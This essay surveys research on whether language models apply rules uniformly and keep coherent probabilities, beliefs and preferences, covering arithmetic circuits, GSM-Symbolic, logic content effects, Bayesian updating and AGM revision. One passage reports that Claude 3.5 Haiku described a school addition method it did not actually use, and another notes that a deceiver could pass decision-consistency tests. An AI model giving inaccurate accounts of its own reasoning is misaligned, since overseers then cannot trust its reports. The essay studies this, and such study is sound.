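The test has to compare equally hard problems because harder calculations leave more room for mistakes. Qwen3-32B solved about half as many word problems when Barman and colleagues made the numbers harder, but that doesn't show that it treated equally hard problems differently. A model can also pass the test while giving wrong answers. A scorer that added five points to everybody's debt ratio would treat all applicants alike, but it would refuse many people whom the 40% rule would accept.

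### How a small network learned to add

Researchers have examined the inner workings of networks that add to see whether one procedure handles every case. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the clearest example of a single procedure in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock. On a 12-hour dial, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. Their dial had 113 positions, and they trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

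The network quickly got the training pairs right but did badly on the others, so at first it had only memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on pairs it had never seen rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure it had learned. On a 12-hour dial, it would add 9 and 5 like this:

1. Turn each number into an angle. At 30° per hour, 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine.
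2. Combine the angles with trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives the sine and cosine of 420°, which is the same direction as 60°.
3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its own angle and 60°. The answer 2 lies at 60° and scores cos 0°, or 1. The answer 3 lies at 90° and scores cos 30°, or about 0.87.
4. Repeat with a different number of degrees per hour and add up the scores. At 150° per hour, 2 scores 1 again, but 3 scores −0.87. The totals are 2 for the right answer and 0 for its neighbour.

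The real network relied on five such speeds. For numbers *a* and *b*, its score for a possible answer *c* was approximately a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos( 2πk (a + b − c) / 113 ),

with a different whole number *k* for each speed. Every term is greatest when *c* is the correct answer, whichever pair the network receives. When the researchers removed the five speeds from the network's calculations, its accuracy fell to chance, and when they removed everything else, its performance slightly improved. This is strong evidence of what Davies called a causal common factor.

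The general procedure formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and a penalty on large parameters later removed the memorised part. Without some such pressure towards simplicity, the network did not learn to solve unseen pairs. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that changing other training settings could lead networks to learn different mechanisms for the same task. So a network can learn to apply one rule to every case, though this one was tested on easy problems, which used only 113 numbers and no names or topics.

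### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text, and the method they learn is messier. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models from the Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J families. To find which parts of a model affected its answers, they replaced some of its activity on one problem, such as 226 − 68, with its activity on another, such as 21 + 17. A few components copied the numbers to the end of the text, where the middle and later layers produced the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or roughly 1.5%, accounted for most of this computation.

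Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One became active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of answers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of answers that end in 8, and a third does the same for answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Of the 31 whole numbers from 150 to 180, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and only 158 also leaves a remainder of 2, so it is the only answer whose score all three neurons raise. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

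Researchers could match 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable pattern. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell by less. On average, more heuristics applied to the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, but they gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. Two subtractions of the same size and wording can therefore have different chances of success because the heuristics happen to fit one better than the other.

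The researchers looked for patterns that people can recognise, so they may have missed a more unified description. The models they studied also read a number such as 226 as a single symbol. As the researchers point out, the methods people learn at school depend on separating the digits, and a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers described in the Transformer Circuits Thread how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It works along two routes at once:

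- The approximate route combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and gives a sum near 92.
- The exact route looks only at the last digits. A component that responds to a 6 and a 9 indicates that the sum ends in 5, like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums.
- Later components combine the two results. Of the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

When the researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer, its output described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. In their explanation, the model learned to describe addition from text in which people explain the school method, but learned to add through a separate process. So a user who asked the model for its rule would get a correct rule for addition, but not the one the model used.

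#### One mechanism or many?

A rival account, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), proposes that three language models add by a version of the clock procedure. Nikankin and colleagues regard the periodic features this procedure uses as one part of a larger mechanism, which seems right. A component that indicates "ends in 5" is itself periodic, because it responds to every tenth number, so the two accounts partly describe the same thing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also reports neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that track the last digit of a sum, its tens digit and its remainder when divided by other numbers. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) concludes that what looks like a single mechanism for addition is many interacting parts.

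A system with many parts can still apply a rule uniformly. The school method of addition combines a memorised table with a procedure for carrying, which is general because it works the same way in every column. Large language models seem to represent carrying, but not very precisely. In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), a model's internal activity clustered by the digit it was about to write, with subdivisions by the number carried, and errors were common between the digit clusters. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a similar explanation by Wen and colleagues, in which noise pushes the carry signal across a boundary, so ten-digit sums are often off by one. If this is right, the chance of an error depends on how close a sum is to a boundary, which plays no part in the rule for addition.

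Training can make a model carry more precisely. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small model trained on multiplication problems with a space before each digit of the answer learned to represent the carry explicitly. It suggests that large models fall short because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

#### Using addition in new places

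A general rule should also work as one step in a larger problem. *Compositionality* is the ability to combine familiar operations in new ways, and there is good evidence that models reuse parts of their arithmetic like this. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the component that adds numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. In one reference, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which it could do by adding 36 to 1959. In an experiment published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers replaced this component with the one for two numbers ending in 9. The prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the component supplies the last digit.

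*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition for hours, days and months. To find the month six months after August, it would add 8 and 6 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. *Assign and Add* (2026) found that a small model used the same addition circuit for plain numbers and for variables that stood for numbers.

These studies suggest that the addition step often carries over from one topic to another. But a model must first recognise that a problem calls for addition and pick out the right numbers. The Anthropic study left open how Claude does this across many kinds of text. If a change of wording makes a model fail, the error may be in this earlier step.

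### Names, numbers and irrelevant details

To test sensitivity to wording, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, started with GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school mathematics problems that many models may have seen in training. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and made 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They also made versions with one or two extra clauses, and versions with a detail that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the 25 models they tested:

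| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Most models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Accuracy also varied between the 50 sets of new problems, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B. Except for two OpenAI models, every model always chose its most probable next word, so random word choice does not explain the variation in their scores. If a model handled all 50 versions of a problem by one reliable method, it would get them all right and score the same on every set. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns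 from their training data instead of reasoning.

#### How large is the effect?

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-examined the drop in scores from the original problems to the new versions. There were only 100 originals, so a model's score on them could be several points too high or too low by chance. After accounting for the similarity between versions of the same problem, they found a statistically significant change in only 8 of 20 models. Mirzadeh and colleagues had acknowledged that their results would not be significant on one alternative test, though they did not think that test was appropriate.

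The new versions also contained larger numbers. To allow for this, Długosz and colleagues measured the numerical load of each problem by adding the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in it. Our stamp problem, with 36 and 59, has a load of about 3.3, and changing the numbers to 360 and 590 raises it to 5.3. Once they accounted for load, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

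The remaining failures had different causes. Phi-2 seemed to have trouble with arithmetic, because its drop disappeared when it wrote a program and a computer did the calculation. Gemma-2b showed no significant drop when prompted to list the known quantities first, so it may have been losing track of what each number referred to. For two other models, the researchers could find no explanation except reliance on patterns learned in training. Those two are the best evidence in this group that familiarity itself made problems easier for a model to solve.

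A non-significant result does not show that a model treats all versions alike, because with so few original problems the test could miss a real difference of a few points. The re-analysis also covers only older public models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) later found a drop in every model it tested on GSM-Symbolic, but it used the same problems, so larger numbers may explain part of that drop too.

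#### Extra clauses and irrelevant details

The versions with extra clauses test compositionality. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. One extra clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. A second gives 25% off any bill over $10, which reduces the cost to $18. A model that applied every step equally well would still make more mistakes on longer problems, but each extra step should multiply its accuracy by about the same factor. For Phi-3-mini, the first clause multiplied accuracy by 0.79 and the second by 0.59.

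Mirzadeh and colleagues took this kind of accelerating decline as a sign that models do not reason formally. But the discount clause is harder than the lower-price clause, because it requires the model to check a condition and calculate a percentage, while the lower price mostly repeats an existing step. GPT-4o and o1-preview handled both clauses much better than the smaller models, so the cause of the decline was not common to all language models, even in 2024.

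The errors caused by irrelevant details are harder to explain away, and Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine them. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another problem, o1-preview took 10% off a shopping bill because the question mentioned that prices had been lower last year. The question asked what the customer should pay now, which was $291, but the model answered $261.90. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem before the one with the irrelevant detail generally did not restore its accuracy.

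A model's defender could say that textbook problems seldom include irrelevant details, so treating every number as relevant is usually a good strategy. That explains the mistake, but it also confirms that the model relied on a habit that works for typical problems. Its answer was still wrong, because the small kiwis should have been counted too. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that the results of a pupil who really understood mathematics would not vary so much when only the names changed, but they did not test any pupils, so the study doesn't show how much worse models are than children.

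Letting the model run code solves only part of the problem. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared written reasoning with two methods of running code on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, and neither method made the model's answers more robust. Written reasoning did slightly better, though the differences were not significant. This is compatible with Phi-2's improvement, because running code prevents mistakes in multiplying large numbers but doesn't correct mistakes in the program itself, such as a step that wrongly subtracts five kiwis.

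### Common rules and probable answers

Shift ciphers offer a cleaner test of whether familiarity matters. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 2, "loan" becomes "nqcp", and with a shift of 13 it becomes "ybna". The decoding rule in both cases is to count back by the shift. But people on internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, while a shift of 2 is rare. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains that comparing shifts separates how common a task is from how complex it is. If a model counts back one letter at a time, a shift of 13 takes more steps and should be harder.

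In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4 decoded the common shift cipher better than the rare one. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the length and probability of each message. If the shift made no difference, a gap this large would be expected less than once in ten million tries. The older GPT-3.5 also decoded the common cipher better, but it was too weak at encoding for a useful comparison, with success rates of 2% on the common cipher and zero on the rare one.

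A model's accuracy also depends on how probable the correct answer is. "The bank approved my loan" and "The bank approved my moan" are equally easy to decode by rule, but the first is much more likely to appear in ordinary text. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested six models on ciphers, Pig Latin, swapping articles and reversing text. All six did better when the correct answer was probable text. One was o1, which OpenAI had trained specifically to reason. It did substantially better than earlier models on many of the tasks, but its accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer. The title of the earlier study refers to this dependence as a leftover of training on next-word prediction.

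Favouring probable answers is a failure of rule-based rationality, but it may be a sensible choice of means. Suppose a decoder arrives at "moan" and is 80% sure it counted correctly. If "loan" is fifty times as common in that sentence, and a counting error would probably have turned "loan" into "moan", then "loan" is the better guess. A person reading a smudged letter guesses in the same way. If most messages are ordinary sentences, this strategy gives more correct answers overall, though it does worse on unusual ones. It becomes a poor means once the decoder can count reliably, because the decoder can then get the answer from the rule without guessing.

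### Beliefs that interfere with logic

People also fail to apply rules uniformly, and the evidence for this is especially good in logic. Take the argument "All mammals breathe air, and all whales breathe air, so all whales are mammals." The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises. Replacing whales with parrots leaves the form unchanged and makes the mistake obvious. Psychologists call the influence of prior beliefs on such judgements a *content effect*. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites studies of people going back to the 1960s and more recent studies that found the same tendency in language models. In one of the recent studies, models tended to judge plausible conclusions valid whether or not they followed from the premises.

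The models may still have a rule. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), Kim and colleagues traced how language models evaluate such arguments and found that the models had learned a way of reasoning that does not depend on content, but that it was entangled with their knowledge of the world. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) adds that some components carry beliefs about the subject matter into the reasoning. A model may therefore contain a general procedure but apply it unevenly because these beliefs also affect the answer. Something similar may happen when people accept the whale argument on first reading even though they can explain why it is invalid.

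Both papers come from a 2026 competition that scored systems on uniformity as well as accuracy. Its formula was

score = accuracy / ( 1 + ln( 1 + CE ) ),

where CE is the size of the content effect. If beliefs make no difference, CE is zero and the system keeps its full accuracy. If CE is 1 on the competition's scale, the system's accuracy is divided by about 1.7. Under this formula, a somewhat less accurate system can beat one that does very well on believable arguments and badly on the rest.

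### Long solutions

Length is harder to test fairly because a longer solution is also more work. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) used four puzzles whose size the researchers could control. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A single rule works for any number of disks: move all but the largest disk out of the way, move the largest, then put the others back on top. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and taking people across a river.

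The study compared models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1, with similar models that do not. The models without extended reasoning did better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on moderately complex ones. Both kinds failed on the most complex puzzles, however much computation they used. One might think that if the models had learned the general rule, they should have been able to keep applying it.

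Critics replied that some failures came from limits on how much a model can write and others from puzzles with no solution. A Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks needs 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. Small error rates compound over so many moves. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time and could not correct its mistakes would solve the seven-disk puzzle 88% of the time, the ten-disk puzzle 36% of the time and the fifteen-disk puzzle almost never, even though it applied the rule equally well at every move. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made the same kind of calculation for individual tokens. It also noted that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, so a model would get no credit even for correctly answering that the puzzle can't be solved.

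Answer length cannot explain every kind of failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which also objected to the unsolvable puzzles, notes that models wrote much less when a puzzle exceeded their limits, and suggests that the models had implicitly recognised they could not finish. They may also have given up on puzzles they could have solved, much as the models Everitt and colleagues tested took too few measurements.

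A fairer experiment would measure the accuracy of each move, or compare puzzles with solutions of similar length. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) says that a checkers puzzle of size *N* takes (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves. With *N* = 5 that is 35 moves, close to the 31 needed for the Tower of Hanoi with five disks. If a model could solve one puzzle but not the other, length would not be the reason, though the puzzles might still differ in how many moves are available at each step. Experimenters would also need to give people the same puzzles, because few of us could write out the 1,023 moves for ten disks without a mistake, even if we fully understood the rule.

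### Enforcing the rule from outside

A developer can make a system apply logical rules uniformly without making its model apply them more uniformly. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* does this by having a language model translate each argument into logical formulas and a program called Prover9 decide whether the argument is valid. Prover9 receives only the formulas and applies the same rules whatever the argument is about. The system can also discard irrelevant premises by using Prover9 to check whether removing them affects the argument's validity.

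The model can still mistranslate an argument. If it turned "all whales breathe air" into "only whales breathe air", Prover9 would correctly evaluate the wrong argument. If the model made more such errors on unfamiliar subjects, arguments about those subjects would be judged less accurately, even though Prover9 treated all the formulas alike.

Proof assistants such as Lean bring the same division of labour to mathematics. A person or a model writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. The program rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it or how plausible the result is. It cannot check whether the formal statement expresses the theorem its author intended.

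A checker also does not ensure that the model is equally good at finding proofs in every field. Suppose a model writes a valid proof on 60% of its attempts in a familiar field and 20% in an unfamiliar one. In both fields, every proof that passes the checker is valid. If the model can make ten independent attempts at each theorem, its chance of success is 1 − 0.4^10, or over 99.9%, in the familiar field and 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, in the unfamiliar one. Someone who saw only the finished proofs could easily mistake the reliability of the whole system, with its checker and repeated attempts, for that of the model.

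At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, Google DeepMind solved four of the six problems with a pair of specialised systems, one of which wrote its proofs in Lean after people had translated the problems into formal language. In 2025, a version of the company's Gemini model solved five of the six in ordinary language, and human judges marked its answers. The later result is better evidence of what a model can do without a checker, and it makes the kiwi mistakes that models made in 2024 a poor guide to the abilities of later models. But it doesn't show that the model treats equivalent problems alike. Testing that would require giving the model the same problems in different wordings, with unfamiliar names and irrelevant details.

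The lender could apply the 40% rule without Lean. A language model could read each applicant's income and debts from the documents, and a few lines of ordinary code could calculate the ratio and compare it with 40%. The code would treat every pair of numbers alike. But if the model misread payslips in unusual formats more often than standard ones, applicants with unusual payslips would still be more likely to get the wrong decision.

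## Do a model's beliefs and preferences fit together as logic and probability require?

If the lender's model misreads a payslip, someone can catch the error by checking the document. No document records the probability that an applicant will default next year, but the model's answers can still be checked against each other. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.6 that she will repay her loan and, in another conversation, a probability of 0.6 that she won't. These answers are inconsistent whatever her finances, because the two probabilities should add up to 1.

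Norms against such combinations are coherence norms, like the norm of means-end coherence. They belong to rule-based rationality because they apply to every set of attitudes, whatever the attitudes are about. The rule that credences in a claim and its negation should sum to 1 applies to claims about loans, infections and elections, just as the 40% rule applies to every applicant. The rule about credences is weak, since a person can satisfy it by being 99% sure that the Moon is made of cheese and 1% sure that it is not. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, it does not apply to models trained only to predict text.

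### Two bets and a sure loss

The best-known argument for coherent credences imagines an agent that bets. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, trace the case for coherence back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in a claim should regard $0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. So an agent with the credences above will pay $0.60 for a ticket on "she will repay" and $0.60 for a ticket on "she won't", or $1.20 in total. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent gets $1 back and loses $0.20 whatever the applicant does. If both credences were 0.4, the agent would be willing to sell the two tickets for $0.80 and would then owe the buyer $1. It is safe from both kinds of loss only if

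cr(p) + cr(not-p) = 1.

The bets reveal a fault that is there whether or not the agent bets. The two tickets together are worth exactly $1, but the agent values them at $1.20. An agent could avoid the loss by refusing to bet, but its valuations would still be wrong. A credit scorer never bets, but it can have the same fault. Joyce's argument from accuracy supports the same rule and does not depend on money.

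Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models often broke the rules of probability in systematic ways that resembled people's mistakes. Newer models do better in some conditions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) checked whether probabilities summed to 1, whether a claim got at least as much probability as any claim that implies it, and whether equivalent claims got the same probability. Answers from separate conversations frequently broke these rules, but the stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation. Coherence within a conversation is weaker evidence of coherent beliefs than it seems, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 0.6 can produce a consistent second answer by subtracting 0.6 from 1.

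Probability also requires the rate for a whole population to equal the average of its groups' rates, weighted by group size. If half of all applicants are self-employed, and 10% of the self-employed and 4% of the rest default, the overall default rate must be 7%. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* reports that models' estimates widely violate this rule, and that combining a model's estimates for small groups gave better figures than asking it about the whole population. The models' answers about the groups therefore contained information that was missing from their direct answers.

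### Learning from evidence

Bayes' rule says how a credence should change when evidence arrives. Let D be the claim that an applicant will default and E the news that she has missed a phone bill. Then

P(D | E) = P(E | D) P(D) / [ P(E | D) P(D) + P(E | not-D) P(not-D) ].

Suppose the model's credence in D is 0.2, and it estimates that 60% of people who default have missed a phone bill, compared with 15% of people who repay. Given that she has missed one, its new credence should be 0.12/(0.12 + 0.12), or 0.5. The calculation is simpler with odds. The odds of default start at 1 to 4, a missed bill is four times as likely if she will default, and multiplying by four gives even odds.

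Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this with everyday statements. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The researchers measured how probable the model made each name before and after the evidence, and how probable it made the evidence after each name. From these they calculated two quantities:

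expected update = log [ P(E | Austen) / P(E | Shakespeare) ]

observed update = log [ P(Austen | E) / P(Shakespeare | E) ] − log [ P(Austen) / P(Shakespeare) ]

For a perfect Bayesian, the two are always equal. The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between them, calculated here over 6,460 combinations of names, evidence and preceding conversation. The models came from the Falcon 3, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia families and had been trained only to predict text. The coefficient rose from 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with nearly 15 billion. Across all the models, its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.906.

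But a model that always updated exactly half as much as it should would get a perfect coefficient, and every model updated too little. For the large Qwen model, the observed update grew by only 0.48 for each unit of expected update. At that rate, the missed phone bill would raise a credence of 0.2 to about 0.33 instead of 0.5. It is also unclear whether these probabilities are credences, since people may write "I prefer social observers" more often before naming Austen than after. A model that captured this habit accurately would score lower for it. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not match the beliefs a model acts on.

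Other results give less reason to expect larger or newer models to do better. Fluri and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 was no more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5. Imran and colleagues suspect this was because the study measured the size of errors, which can penalise a model for being more confident. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that models of various families and release years did not update accurately unless they reasoned first, even in a simple problem with an exact solution. These findings can all be true, since larger models may adjust their probabilities in the right direction more reliably but still get the values wrong.

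Obeying Bayes' rule may not be the best way to get answers right. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a learned heuristic, which often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. They infer that the models' probabilities describe the world badly. If the lender's model greatly overestimated how many good borrowers miss phone bills, applying Bayes' rule would carry that mistake into its conclusion, while a less coherent heuristic might correct it and give a more accurate forecast.

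#### Beliefs that drift

Coherence also limits how a belief may change when no new evidence arrives. If you know you will be 80% confident tomorrow, you should be 80% confident today. More generally, the average of the credences you might have later should equal the credence you have now. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers left in the prompt. Those answers add no outside information, so the model's average probabilities should stay the same. When Llama-3.1-8B answered a commonsense question this way, its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Measurements on 50 questions from three benchmarks also showed drift in OLMo-3-7B. The researchers reduced the drift by starting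 the list with a few answers that the model had given separately, or by training the model to match its early predictions to its later ones.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it can't reach immediately, but their accuracy figures make this doubtful. On the commonsense benchmark, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked once in the ordinary way, but the probabilities it settled on after repeated answers were right only 50% of the time. Starting with five separate answers brought accuracy back to 78%. The settled probabilities seem to depend a good deal on the list of answers in the prompt, and if the model had held the belief all along, accuracy should not have fallen so far. Kim and colleagues also point out that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian belief. A model that answered "A" with probability 0.9 whatever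 anyone told it would satisfy the property while ignoring all evidence.

### Giving up beliefs

People often believe something without attaching a number to it. The leading theory of how to revise such beliefs comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and is known as AGM after their initials. According to *Logic of Belief Revision*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, AGM and its descendants still form the core of the field. The theory sets conditions, called postulates, that any rational revision must meet. Suppose the lender's agent believes that an applicant, Ana, works at a bakery and rents her flat, and then learns something new about her.

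- *Success*: the agent accepts the new information.
- *Consistency*: its resulting beliefs do not contradict each other, unless the new information contradicts itself.
- *Inclusion*: it adds nothing beyond the new information and what follows from that together with its old beliefs. If it learns that Ana has a second job, it may not also conclude that she is short of money.
- *Preservation*: if the new information is compatible with its old beliefs, it keeps them all. Ana's second job is no reason to stop believing that she rents her flat.

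K is the set of old beliefs, K + α is everything that follows from K together with the new information α, and K ∗ α is the set of revised beliefs. Inclusion requires K ∗ α to contain nothing outside K + α. Preservation requires K ∗ α to contain all of K whenever K does not contain not-α.

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tested seven language models on 2,400 artificial scenarios built around these and related postulates. It uses "Preservation" a little more broadly, to mean that beliefs unrelated to the new information should stay the same. If Ana leaves the bakery, for example, the agent has to give up its belief about her job but should still believe that she rents her flat. All seven models satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates but systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. Over several successive revisions, the models often kept beliefs they should have retracted and dropped beliefs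 that the new information did not affect. Models trained to reason, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models but deteriorated faster over a series. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 date from early 2025, so newer models may do better.

A high score on Success is not very impressive, because a model could get one by agreeing with whatever it was told last or by being too agreeable in general. Nor should an agent accept every new claim. If an email says that Ana earns $90,000 a month, the agent should probably doubt it. Inclusion and Preservation are harder to satisfy because the model has to keep track of which beliefs depend on which.

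Philosophers also disagree about whether reason always requires following AGM's postulates. The course notes *RG FormEp Session 1* give an example about three composers. You believe that Satie is French and that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, but you aren't sure whether those two are Italian or French. You then learn that all three are compatriots. This is compatible with what you believe, so Preservation requires you to keep believing that Satie is French and conclude that the others are too. Many people would instead start to wonder whether all three are Italian, which doesn't seem irrational. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) adds that such theories usually assume agents who see every logical consequence of their beliefs, and that there is no generally accepted account of which beliefs to give up. These doubts do little to excuse a model that forgets where Ana lives because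 she has changed jobs.

### Do stated probabilities explain decisions?

A model might give coherent probabilities but ignore them when it acts. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in medical diagnosis in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The heart disease and diabetes cases came from real patient records, and the cases of fever and crying in children came from statistical models that a paediatric expert had built. They tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, using 200 cases per task and five repetitions.

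Their main test checks whether a model's stated probability reflects all the information it has that bears on its decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses 20 of them and clears the rest. If the 30% reflects all that information, the 20 should be no more likely to be ill than the other 80. If 12 of the 20 turn out to be ill, compared with 18 of the other 80, the model's decisions used information that the 30% left out. The test works whatever the model's preferences are, because preferences can explain why a model diagnoses cautiously but not why the patients it diagnoses are ill more often than others given the same probability.

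All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To measure how badly, Yamin and colleagues predicted who was ill from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama and about 5% or 6% for the others. They call the failures small for the strongest models, although the reduction was 22% for DeepSeek on heart disease. They also tested whether higher probabilities moved a model towards the decisions that make more sense for sick patients. Nine combinations passed clearly, six were consistent with a weaker version of the condition, and one, Llama on fever, failed.

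Passing both tests would show only that a model behaves like some roughly rational agent with those beliefs, and a clever deceiver could pass too. Doing well on these tests also did not guarantee coherent probabilities. The researchers checked whether a model's overall probability matched the average of its probabilities for subgroups. The errors were typically much larger than those of an ordinary statistical model, and no language model was consistently best.

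*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reported a more favourable result. Its models chose whether to take on contracts, and their choices were approximately rational given the chances of success they had reported. The researchers tested whether the choices fitted a preference for more money over less, combined with any degree of caution about risk. A model could pass this test and fail the one about patients, because a decision can be sensible given a stated probability even when that probability leaves out information the model has.

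The broadest test also had the most positive result. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models such as GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 2 a large set of questionnaires, reasoning problems and games from psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and collective behaviour. They found a high level of rationality overall, especially in larger models, and better results in realistic scenarios than in abstract ones.

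Much of this benchmark measures something other than coherence. Some of the questionnaires ask how much the respondent enjoys thinking or how well it manages its emotions, and a model can give the approved answers even if its beliefs don't fit together. The benchmark's games also apply inconsistent standards, since it counts cooperation as rational in some group games but betrayal as rational in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The benchmark's favourable result therefore doesn't contradict *AGM-Bench*, which tested whether models retract the right beliefs and no others.

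### Preferences

Preferences can be incoherent too. An agent's preferences are *transitive* if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Suppose the lender's agent prefers phoning applicants to emailing them, emailing to sending letters, and sending letters to phoning. If it would pay a cent for each switch to a method it prefers, it could pay three cents and end up where it started, a sure loss like that of the two tickets. Preferences are *complete* if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. If preferences over a list of outcomes are transitive and complete, we can give each outcome a number, its *utility*, so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers.

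Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such an order in 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked the models which of two they would prefer. Because models do not always answer the same way, the researchers gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and fitted these to the answers with the formula

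P( x preferred to y ) = Φ( ( μ(x) − μ(y) ) / √( σ²(x) + σ²(y) ) ),

where Φ turns the result into a probability by the normal curve. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, another outcome has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

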